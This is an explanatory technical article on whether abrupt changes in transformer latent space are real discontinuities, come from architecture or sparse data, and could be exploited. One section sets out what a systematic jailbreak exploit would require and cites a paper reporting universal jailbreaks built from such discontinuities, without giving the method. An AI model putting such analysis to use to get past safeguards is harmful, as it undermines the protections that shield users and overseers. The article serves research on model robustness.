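# Irregularities in the latent space of transformer models: whether they can be exploited, and whether architecture or sparse training data causes them

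## What is a latent space, and what would an irregularity in it be?

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Its latent space is the space in which these vectors lie, from the first layer to the last. At some places in this space, a small change in the input changes the output more abruptly than one would expect, or the vectors form an uneven pattern. Researchers have called such places irregularities, discontinuities or singularities, often without distinguishing between the terms.

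Irregularities might come from the transformer's design, in which case the remedy is a new design, or from gaps in the text it learned from, in which case the remedy is more data. Someone might also be able to use irregularities on purpose to make a model misbehave. Their cause and their potential for misuse both depend on what happens between a prompt and the model's next word.

### From a sentence to the next word

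Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used the unfinished sentence "The house at the end of the street was very" as a test prompt in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. One of the models they tested, Qwen2-0.5B, has about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is small enough to serve as an example.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units that the model processes. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual vocabulary as common words, frequent word segments such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters, so that the tokenizer can spell out any word. Each token has a number. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello", "world" and "!" become 7592, 2088 and 999. These numbers are only labels, so tokens 2088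 and 2089 need not be related.

The model then uses each number to look up a row in a table. This row is a vector called the input embedding. In Qwen2-0.5B the table has 151,936 rows of 896 numbers each, or about 136 million numbers, more than a quarter of the model. GPT-2, an older model, adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the sentence. Many newer models instead account for position during the attention step described below.

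If every word is one token, the sentence is now ten vectors. Each of them passes through 24 layers, and every layer adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this running total as the residual stream. For the vector x at one position, a layer does two additions:

y = x + attention(norm(x))

x′ = y + FFN(norm(y))

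Attention moves information between positions. From each normalised vector the model computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each by multiplying with a learned matrix. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values at that position and all earlier ones:

attentionᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with weights aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_k)

Here d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

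softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores are ten times as large, the highest one gets more than 0.9999 of the weight. Softmax therefore averages across the inputs when scores are small and selects almost only the highest-scoring input when they are large. Qwen2-0.5B runs 14 such attention heads in parallel in each layer, and another learned matrix combines their results. The vector for "very" can thus take in information from "house" and "street".

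The feed-forward network (FFN) works on each position separately. In its simplest form it is FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out, where W_in and W_out are learned matrices and g is a non-linear function applied to each number.

Normalisation, the "norm" in the formulas, keeps the vectors at a steady size. Qwen2 uses a version called RMSNorm:

norm(x) = γ ⊙ √d · x / |x|

RMSNorm rescales a vector to length √d, about 30 for a width of d = 896, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor in γ. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates first and adds a learned offset at the end. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) points out that normalisation keeps the vectors entering attention within a fixed distance of zero that depends only on the model's own parameters. This bound matters for questions about steepness.

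After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position, the one for "very", and multiplies it by an output matrix to get 151,936 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these into probabilities. A program then takes the most probable token or draws one at random, usually after raising each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to 1. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens. Janiak and colleagues give "quiet" as the top prediction for this sentence. The program appends the chosen token and the procedure starts again.

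Real models differ from this outline in places. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) lists several variants, including models that normalise after attention and mixture-of-experts models, which route different tokens through different subnetworks. A single fixed FFN formula does not describe a mixture-of-experts model.

### Continuity and steepness

With ordinary text, the model's input vectors all come from the embedding table. But the calculations above work for any vector of the right length, including one halfway between the embeddings of two tokens. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that language models attach complex meanings to such blends of embeddings, which mean nothing to a person.

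Continuity is a meaningful question only because these in-between inputs exist. There are finitely many real prompts up to a given length, so none lies arbitrarily close to another, and any function defined only on them is trivially continuous.

A function f is continuous at a point x if f(y) is as close to f(x) as we like whenever y is close enough to x. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |y − x| < δ implies |f(y) − f(x)| < ε. A discontinuity is a point where this fails, so some arbitrarily small changes in the input still change the output by at least a fixed amount.

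Continuity sets no limit on how steep a function may be. The Lipschitz constant does. As Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) define it in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, a function is Lipschitz continuous if some number K satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K |x − y| for all x and y,

and the smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. The function tanh(x), for instance, has a constant of 1. The function √|x| has no jump anywhere and yet has no Lipschitz constant either, because its slope grows without limit as x approaches zero.

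Castin and colleagues also use a local Lipschitz constant, which measures steepness at a single input. The ordinary constant over a ball of inputs is the upper limit of the local constants inside it, so one steep place can make it huge even if the model's output changes gradually around almost every prompt.

Depth makes large constants possible. When one function feeds another, the constant of the pair is at most the product of the two constants. If each of 24 layers could double a difference, the whole stack could in principle magnify it 2²⁴ times, or nearly 17 million. This upper bound is probably very loose. Castin and colleagues note that theoretical bounds for feed-forward networks are much larger than the true constants.

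A steep continuous function can easily be mistaken for one with a jump. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Compressing it horizontally by a factor of 100 gives σ(100x), which rises from about 0.08 to 0.92 as x goes from −0.025 to 0.025. On a coarse plot this looks like a step, but its Lipschitz constant is finite, at 25. The table compares it with a true step function, which is 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards, over shorter and shorter intervals centred on zero.

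| Length of interval | Change in σ(100x) | Change ÷ length | Change in step function | Change ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.848 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 0.124 | 24.9 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0125 | 25 | 1 | 2,000 |

Over the longest interval, the two functions are hard to tell apart. As the interval shrinks, the ratio for the sigmoid settles at 25, while the ratio for the step function keeps growing. A large change between two nearby inputs therefore shows only that the function is steep. To show a discontinuity, an experimenter would have to keep reducing the gap between the inputs or prove from the formulas that one exists.

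### Four meanings of "irregularity"

Writers use the word, and its near-synonyms, for at least four different things.

One kind of irregularity is a sharp boundary between two behaviours. The output hardly changes on either side of the boundary but changes quickly across it. Janiak and colleagues describe this pattern as "stable regions". The boundary is a property of the function the model computes, and the Lipschitz constant directly measures its sharpness.

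Another kind of irregularity is a single badly learned point. A tokenizer's vocabulary can contain a token that almost never occurs in the training text. Training then gives the model little information about where that token's vector belongs, so the model may mishandle the token wherever it appears. Some "glitch tokens" arise this way. The vector is in the wrong place, even though the function around it can be perfectly smooth.

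Some writers use "irregularity" to mean a region with little training data. Such a gap is a property of the training set and does not by itself imply that the model fails there. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) compares the questions in several standard test sets with a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. In NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions, 21.1% of the 4-grams (runs of four consecutive units of text) and 44.4% of the 5-grams never occur in the corpus. Many of the missing strings are ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". Models constantly process word sequences that are absent from their training data, and they must do so by combining familiar parts. A gap in the data is interesting only when the model's behaviour goes wrong there and not in comparable places with better coverage.

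The last meaning is geometrical. A space is a manifold if every small patch of it resembles flat space of one fixed dimension, as a small patch of the Earth's surface resembles a plane. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, ask whether a model's token embeddings fit this description. For them, a token is irregular if its neighbourhood has very high curvature or contains a singularity, such as a sharp point. This kind of irregularity concerns how the embeddings are arranged in space, and showing that the model's output also changes steeply there takes a further argument or an experiment.

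The four can occur together. For example, a rare token might have a misplaced vector in a thinly covered region, close to a boundary between behaviours. But evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and treating it as such causes much confusion.

### Three possible causes

Where a model's output changes abruptly, the architecture may be responsible. Robinson and colleagues raise this possibility for the instabilities they expect near irregular tokens, because a language model's inputs and outputs come from a fixed, finite list, while its internal calculations rely on a smooth space. An architectural weakness, in the strict sense, remains even after someone changes or completes the training data.

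An irregularity may instead come from a gap in the training data. Training does little to constrain what the model does in regions with few or no examples. This kind of irregularity is a data artefact, and it should disappear once suitable examples fill the gap.

Or nothing may be wrong, because the task itself is abrupt. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) make this idea precise in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*. For a function that answers yes or no about a string of bits, each 1 or −1, the sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The extreme case is parity, the question of whether a string contains an even number of −1s. Flipping any single bit reverses the answer, so every string of n bits has sensitivity n, the maximum.

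Natural language lies somewhere in between. Hahn and colleagues had a language model suggest replacements for "funny" in the film review "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", which a classifier scored as fully positive (+1). With "bleak", the score fell to −1. When they replaced "gorgeous" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" the same way, the review stayed fully positive with every suggestion. A classifier whose score changed equally little in both cases would be worse. Similarly, changing the last word of the house sentence from "very" to "in" changes the top prediction from "quiet" to "a", as English grammar requires.

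Researchers have to rule out a real change in meaning before they can compare architecture and sparse data as causes of an abrupt change. Suppose a researcher retrains the model on fuller data and the abrupt change is still there. By the definitions above, the researcher would attribute it to the architecture. But if the meaning of the sentence really does reverse at that point, that conclusion would be wrong, because every competent model has to change its output there, whatever its design. More data could even make the change sharper as the model learns the distinction better.

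When a model's answer changes, we should check whether the right answer has changed too. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review shouldn't affect how the model classifies it, so if the output changes a lot, we should look for the cause in the model's architecture or training data.

### What systematic exploitation would require

An attacker can systematically exploit an irregularity only if real text can reach it. Researchers often study latent space by changing vectors inside the model, for example by adding a chosen direction to the residual stream, which is called activation steering. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, steering almost surely moves the model into a state that no prompt can produce. Text is made of separate tokens, so all possible prompts together produce only a countable set of internal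 states in a continuous space. For Qwen2-0.5B, there are about 6.6 × 10⁵¹ sequences of ten tokens, but even these reach only a finite number of points. An irregularity found by changing vectors directly may therefore be one that no prompt can reach.

The theorem applies only to exact matches. A prompt might produce a state close enough to a steered one to give the same answer, so chat users may still be able to cause the same effects as steering. However, the theorem does mean that a steering experiment alone cannot show that they can.

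The attacker must also be able to choose the result. Text that makes a model produce gibberish reveals a fault, but it gives the attacker no control over what the model does. Finally, the effect must repeat in different conversations and on other runs, even when sampling at a higher temperature may pick different tokens. For the broadest claims, the same input must also cause the failure in other models, which is called transfer.

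In *Exploiting Latent Space Discontinuities for Building Universal LLM Jailbreaks*, Paim, Mansilha and colleagues (2025) describe an architectural vulnerability related to sparse training data and report that they exploited it in seven language models.

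## Can a transformer's output jump, or only change steeply?

Paim and colleagues call the weaknesses they exploited "discontinuities". Strictly speaking, a dense transformer, which applies all of its weights to every token, has no discontinuities. If its input vectors change without jumping, so do its output probabilities. Jumps come from other steps, such as picking the most probable token or, in mixture-of-experts models, choosing which experts process a token.

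### Continuity, layer by layer

Attention only multiplies and adds numbers, apart from the softmax, which divides by a sum of exponentials. This sum is always positive, so the softmax never divides by zero. In the feed-forward network, the function g may have a corner, where its slope changes suddenly but its value does not jump. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has one at zero.

All these operations are continuous, so a chain of them is too. Suppose the output probabilities may change by at most ε. Because the last layer is continuous, we can guarantee this by keeping the change in its input below some positive limit. That limit then applies to the output of the layer before, which sets a limit on that layer's input, and so on back to the embeddings. After 24 layers the limit may be extremely small, but it is still greater than zero, which is all continuity requires.

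Normalisation needs more care. The basic RMSNorm formula divides a vector by its own length, which fails at zero. For the vector (t, 0, …, 0), with γ set to 1, the first coordinate of the result is √d for every positive t and −√d for every negative t, however small. In Qwen2-0.5B that would be a jump from about −30 to 30. Programmers avoid it by adding a small constant η, such as 10⁻⁶, under a square root:

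norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(|x|²/d + η)

The function is now continuous everywhere, though it can be very steep near zero. LayerNorm uses the same kind of constant, η, and *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives an upper limit of max|γ|/√η for LayerNorm's Lipschitz constant. If η is 10⁻⁶ and no factor in γ exceeds 1, the Lipschitz constant is at most 1,000.

### How steep attention and normalisation can be

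Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. In a small example, three tokens have the single numbers 0, r and −r as their vectors, and the queries, keys and values equal these inputs. For the token at 0, every attention score is zero, so each token gets a weight of one third and the output is the average, 0. If its input rises slightly, the token at r gains weight and the token at −r loses it. By the formula of Kim and colleagues, the slope at this point is the variance of the three numbers plus one third, or (2r² + 1)/3. That is 1 for r = 1, 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. Because r can be any number, the slope has no upper limit.

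In a real model r cannot grow freely, because normalisation keeps the vectors that enter attention within a fixed distance R of zero. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, proved that attention does have a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, but their estimate grew faster than exponentially with R. Castin and colleagues found a much lower limit for texts of realistic length. For attention in which each token sees only itself and earlier tokens, and for a text of n tokens, the constant is at most

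√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

Here V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Making the text four times as long roughly doubles this limit.

Castin and colleagues also measured the steepness of individual attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In BERT, an older language model, steepness grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a layer was about twice as steep on a text 16 times as long. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, which consisted of one vector followed by many copies of another, it grew as √n, the fastest rate their formula permits for a fixed R. The experiment gives no evidence that a prompt could produce such inputs. In the trained GPT-2, growth on real text could be even faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also had larger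 vectors.

Normalisation limits the steepness of attention but adds steepness of its own. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that LayerNorm turns [1, 2, 3] and [10, 20, 30] into practically the same vector. A given change therefore has ten times as much effect on the smaller vector. The steepness depends on the spread of the coordinates, not the length of the vector, so LayerNorm is steepest at vectors like [100, 100, 100], which is long but has no spread. Measurements on a complete transformer block in the same paper also show that smaller spread goes with greater steepness.

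These effects can multiply from layer to layer. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that normalisation can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even when each layer's weights are small and the activations are linear. It concludes that worst-case guarantees may be uninformative for such networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still describes attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz.

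### Jumps at the input and the output

A chatbot's text can jump even though the model's probabilities are continuous. The input changes in steps, because a user can only replace one token with another, which moves the embedding by a fixed distance. The output also changes in steps, because the program has to pick a single token. Suppose it picks the most probable one, and the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.3999. A shift of just over 0.0001 from the first to the second makes the program print a different word, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word.

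### Jumps inside mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer makes a similar choice inside the model. A router scores all the experts and selects the k with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, weighted by a softmax over their scores.

In a simple example, a layer takes a single number x as input and selects whichever of its two experts has the higher router score. The scores are x for expert 1 and 1 − x for expert 2, so the layer selects expert 1 when x is above 0.5. Expert 1 outputs 4x and expert 2 outputs −2x. The table compares this layer with one that always runs both experts and weights their outputs by a softmax over the two scores.

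| Inputs compared | Change when one expert is selected | Change ÷ distance | Change with both experts | Change ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 3.02 | 151 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | 3.002 | 1,501 | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| 0.4999 and 0.5001 | 3.0002 | 15,001 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

However close the two inputs are, selecting one expert changes the output by at least 3. This is a discontinuity in the strict sense.

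Away from a tie, the selection is stable. The router selects the same experts as long as every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one (*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, 2026). At x = 0.6 the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so x would have to move by 0.1 to change the selection. Theoretical analyses need some such gap because without it, according to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), even a small change in the router's weights could alter the selection for a substantial share of inputs.

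When one expert replaces another, the two have the same score and so the same weight. The output therefore jumps by that weight times the difference between their outputs. In the example, the weight is 1. But if a layer selects two experts with scores of 3 and 1, and a third expert's score rises to 1, the third replaces the second with a weight of only 0.12. Jumps can also be small because the two experts have learned to do similar things.

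In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for a jump in a small image-recognition model that uses four of its 32 experts at a time. They chose an input near a large jump and compared the outputs on either side of the boundary at smaller and smaller distances. The difference persisted as the distance approached zero, but disappeared when they changed the router to phase in an expert gradually as its score approached the cut-off. They also proved that the exact boundaries take up no volume in the input space, although a vector that drifts at random will eventually cross one.

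The same researchers trained small language models with and without the gradual version. Smoothing reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.52 to 34.35 on Wikipedia text and from 44.18 to 42.85 on an attacked version of that text. The attack raised perplexity by about 24% without smoothing and 25% with it, so removing the jumps made the model slightly better in general but not specifically more robust. The general improvement may be partly due to extra computation, because the smoothed model used an additional half an expert per token on average.

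Evidence from a larger model comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it has generated. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to update the model. Both programs use the same weights but round numbers differently. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two such programs running the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of the routers selected different experts in the two programs, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

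Most of these switches had little effect. The average difference between the two programs' output probabilities, measured as KL divergence, was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.0006 for the dense model Qwen3-8B. When Ma and colleagues made the training program reuse the generating program's expert choices, the first figure fell to 0.00075, so routing caused most of the excess. Large differences were rare, but tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one. Reusing the expert choices removed most of that gap as well.

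Developers disagree about how much this matters for training. Ma and colleagues report that the mismatch can cause training to collapse, and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls reusing the choices the most important stability change specific to mixture-of-experts models. But *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that reuse reduced the mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38% without changing how rewards developed during training. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another training system, warns that the benefit may be limited when generation and training run asynchronously. Ma and colleagues used the same Qwen model as *Relax*, so differences in the training set-up probably explain part of the disagreement.

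### Jumps from rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the computed output of a smooth function changes in small jumps. Between 16 and 32, the 16-bit format BF16 can only represent multiples of 0.125. FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps of about 0.016 in this range, and the 32-bit format FP32 has steps of about two millionths. Logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20 in BF16 but remain distinct in FP16.

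Steps of this size hardly matter by themselves, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, always taking the most probable token. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, the outputs differed on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test.

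For TinyLlama-1.1B, 59 of 100 mathematics problems led to different outputs. Where the outputs diverged, the median gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two were exactly equal. In comparable cases without divergence, the median gap was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated in the layers did not distinguish the two groups. Du and colleagues then recomputed only the final logits in FP32 when the gap was tiny, at about 1% of steps. On one type of graphics processor (GPU), this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points.

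A single different token can change a whole answer. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of mathematics answers switched between right and wrong. But on programming tasks, 97.6% of the same model's outputs agreed on whether the program worked, even though only 26.2% matched token for token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, even at a fixed precision, outputs vary with the type and number of GPUs and with how many prompts the system processes at once. The variation was substantial in BF16 and close to zero in FP32.

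The model gave two tokens almost equal probability on these prompts, and its probabilities barely moved when the output text changed. Someone who saw only the text might conclude that the prompts lie at a fragile place in latent space. Experiments on abrupt changes should therefore compare probabilities or logits as well as the output text.

### When a model changes too little

Ordinary continuity concerns small movements of vectors, which users cannot make directly. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about replacing a few tokens in a long prompt, which users can do.

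Let α and β be two prompts of the same length, and let d(α, β) be the fraction of positions at which they differ. T(α) is the model's probability distribution for the token after α. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for prompts of any length that end in the same token,

d(α, β) ≤ δ implies |T(α) − T(β)| ≤ ε.

The threshold δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the prompt.

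The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right, if their positional encoding is compact. An encoding is compact if the numbers that mark a token's position stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes, as in the common sinusoidal and rotary encodings. Every function in the layers must also be continuous, so normalisation needs its small constant η, and a model with top-k routing does not meet the conditions.

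The proof relies on attention computing an average. Because the vectors are bounded, each token's weight before normalisation lies between two positive constants, c and C. If a fraction δ of the tokens changes, their share of the average is at most about δC/c, which shrinks with δ. The first few positions can change a lot because they average over very few tokens. But they make up only a small part of a long prompt, so the proof can count them as a few more changed tokens in the next layer. The last token has to stay the same because its vector also reaches the output directly, through the residual stream.

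Pasten and colleagues derive a further limit, which they call isolation. A model eventually learns an infinite sequence, in their terms, if beyond some length it always gives the correct next symbol a higher probability than any other by a fixed margin. A model that eventually learns the sequence of all zeros cannot also learn 1010010001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. Only about 140 of the first 10,000 symbols in this sequence are ones, and their share keeps falling until it is below δ. Just before each later 1, both sequences end in 0 and are almost identical, so the model has to predict 0 for both and gets the 1 wrong.

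In general, every sequence the model learns has a neighbourhood in which it can learn no other sequence, except those that differ from the first in only finitely many places. So no single model of this kind can learn all periodic sequences, because a sequence with a 1 after every k − 1 zeros is too close to the all-zeros sequence when k is large. A model can avoid this limit only if its predictions have no fixed margin and become less and less certain.

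Here the correct answer changes but the model's answer does not, which is the opposite of an abrupt change. This is a form of what Pasten and colleagues call representational collapse. Parity is an extreme case because flipping any single bit reverses it. Pasten and colleagues point out that Chiang and Cholak computed parity with a transformer by setting η to zero, which brings back the jump in normalisation.

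To test the theorem, Pasten and colleagues gave models an instruction to complete a sequence with 0s and 1s, followed by 190 zeros. For each setting, they made 100 copies and changed a fixed share of the zeros at random positions, but never the last one. Every model predicted the same next token for all 100 copies when one zero was changed, and nearly all models still did when nine were changed (about 5%). Changes near the end had the most effect, and early ones had almost none. The models became much more sensitive when the researchers replaced softmax with a version that the theorem does not cover, which multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the text's length.

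These results fit the theorem, but they are weak evidence that it explains the models' behaviour, because 0 is also the sensible prediction after 189 zeros and a single 1. A test with computer code is more informative because the correct answer changes. Pasten and colleagues took 100 Python functions, made a second version of each with one wrong token, and asked models whether each version would compile. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer for 21% of the pairs, and phi-4 for none. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better but still failed on at least 20% of the pairs. However, the models may be bad at finding syntax errors, and nobody knows whether a change of one token was below their thresholds.

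In another test, Llama 2 7B had to continue patterns with a 1 at regular intervals of 2 to 40 symbols. It failed when the interval was too long, as expected from isolation. But it could handle longer intervals when the prompt showed more repetitions, so some of the failures probably came from too few repetitions.

The theorem shows that a threshold δ exists but doesn't give its value, which may be tiny for a particular model. If the attention scores in one layer range from −7 to 7, one token can have e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as much weight as another. To keep the changed tokens' share of the average below 1% in the worst case, only about one token in 120 million could change. In any prompt with fewer than 1/δ tokens, replacing a single token exceeds the threshold, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It therefore does not rule out sharp boundaries between behaviours in prompts of ordinary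 length.

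## Where do trained models change their output abruptly?

Janiak and colleagues moved a vector inside a trained model in small steps from one prompt's position to another's. They found stable regions, where the output barely changes, separated by boundaries where it changes sharply.

### Moving from one prompt to another

The researchers run two prompts, p_A and p_B, through the first layer and record the vector at the last token of each, which gives the activations A and B. They then run p_A again, replace A after the first layer with a mixture, A + α(B − A), and let the remaining layers run as usual. The mixture goes from A at α = 0 to B at α = 1.

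Let F(X) be the vector that leaves the last layer at the last position when X takes the place of A. The change in output is then

d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|

Janiak and colleagues calculated d(α) at 50 evenly spaced values of α and divided each by d(1), so every curve runs from 0 to 1. If the output changes at a constant rate, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1. If A and B lie in two different stable regions, the curve stays near 0, climbs steeply and levels off near 1.

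Qwen2-0.5B produced the second shape for the sentence about the house at the end of the street, where p_A ended with "very" and p_B with "in". It did the same for two other pairs with different continuations. But the curve was almost straight for a sentence about a dusty book that ended with "a cloud of mist" in one prompt and "a cloud of dust" in the other, and for two other pairs of similar prompts.

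Because d(α) records only the distance from the starting output, the curve could look flat while the output kept changing at a constant distance, like a point moving around a circle. To check for this, Janiak and colleagues compared the logits of the two top predictions ("quiet" and "a" for the house sentence). The difference between the logits followed much the same curve, so for these pairs the flat stretches seem to reflect stable predictions.

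They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve became steeper as the models got larger. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not, and the paper does not explain why. All the OLMo and Qwen2 models tested are dense, so the "sharp jump" in their curves is steep but continuous.

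Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their large sample gives only weak support for this. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 consistently had the same last token, while pairs with a slope above 10 had different ones. In one low-slope pair, one passage is about selling furniture and the other is about striking up a tune, but both end in "the". After a single layer, the vector at "the" probably still depends mostly on the word itself, so A and B are close from the start. The regions may therefore separate last words, or what usually follows them, more than the meanings of whole prompts.

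Similar prompts don't always share a region either. In the larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar pairs differed less. Janiak and colleagues think more capable models may make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, a larger model could also have a boundary between "mist" and "dust".

### Stable regions and linear pieces

Neural networks also have much smaller regions that come directly from their design. If ReLU is a network's only non-linear function, the network is made of linear pieces. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of 0 below x = 0, a slope of 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and a slope of 2 above x = 1. Each neuron adds a corner where it switches on. With many inputs, the pieces are many-sided shapes called polytopes, and the same neurons are active throughout each one.

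A transformer is not exactly linear inside such pieces, because attention is non-linear and many models use smooth functions instead of ReLU. However, one can still count how many gates in a feed-forward network change sign along a path. Each gate controls how much one neuron contributes, and Qwen2-0.5B has 4,864 gates per layer. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates had different signs at A and B, although the output curve typically showed only one steep climb. The true number of sign changes must be higher, because they did not count the other 23 layers or any gate that changed sign and then changed back.

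They conclude that a stable region contains many polytopes, but describe the evidence as indirect. The count compares only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't show where between them the gates change sign. Vectors in the last layer probably move very little while the output is flat, so most of these gates may change sign during the steep climb. In that case, the result is better evidence about the boundary than about the inside of a region. The boundary would consist of a great many small corners close together.

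### Boundaries form during training

Untrained models have polytopes too, but they don't seem to have stable regions. When Janiak and colleagues tested OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B with their initial random weights, the curves were almost straight. The curves became steeper during training, and their steepness levelled off earlier in the smaller model.

The researchers also mapped flat slices through the residual stream of OLMo-7B. Each slice passed through three activations from real prompts. They coloured these red, green and blue, and coloured every other point by how closely its output resembled the outputs of these three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. After 2.75 trillion tokens of training, they formed solid areas with sharp edges. In some slices, a region appeared to split in two during training.

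This is evidence that the architecture alone does not produce these boundaries. Training changes only the weights, not the attention formula, the normalisation or the number of layers. If the design produced the boundaries regardless of the weights, the random models would have them too.

Normalisation probably has too small an effect to explain the steep climbs in trained models. On a straight path between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the direction changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end, so a layer that responds only to direction would produce a slightly S-shaped curve even without training. But random models also normalise their vectors, and their curves are almost straight.

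The architecture may still matter indirectly. Initial weights are usually small, so each layer of an untrained model changes its input only modestly. Some designs might make sharp boundaries easier to learn than others, but testing this would require controlled comparisons between architectures.

A simple shortage of data is an equally poor explanation for the boundaries, because they become sharper as the model sees more text. Boundaries caused by missing examples should fade. Janiak and colleagues also chose their 1,000 pairs from a popular collection of books that they expected most language models to have trained on, so the boundaries appear between passages that the models had probably seen.

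The training data may still partly explain the steep boundary. Training text produces vectors at A and at B, but perhaps none on the path between them, and adding more text may never fill that space. Training would then determine the output at both ends, but not where the output changes in between. This could explain why a steep boundary is possible, but not why the model learns one instead of a gradual boundary.

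The simplest remaining explanation is that the boundary is not a defect but a real distinction the model has learned. The right prediction after "very" differs from the one after "in", so it has to change somewhere on the path between them. A good model should also ignore small variations that make no difference to the next word. The output of a model that does both changes little near each prompt and sharply somewhere in between.

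### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

The interpolation experiments followed earlier work on GPT-2 small by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*. Instead of moving from one prompt to another, they started at one activation and moved away from it in a random direction. In one version they kept the vector's length fixed and rotated it:

x(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + û sin θ)

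Here x̂ is the original direction, û is a direction perpendicular to it, and θ is the angle of rotation. When the starting point came from real text, the output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. A rotation of 40° moves a vector by about two thirds of its length, so the plateau is wide. When the starting point was a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately.

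Some of the flatness comes from how the researchers measured change. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in probability. If two outcomes start at 50% each, a shift of one percentage point gives a divergence of 0.0002, and a shift of ten points gives 0.02, a hundred times as much. Any smooth model therefore looks flat at first on this measure. But this can't explain why real and random starting points behaved differently, because the measure was the same for both. The researchers also compared distances between late-layer vectors, which don't have this problem.

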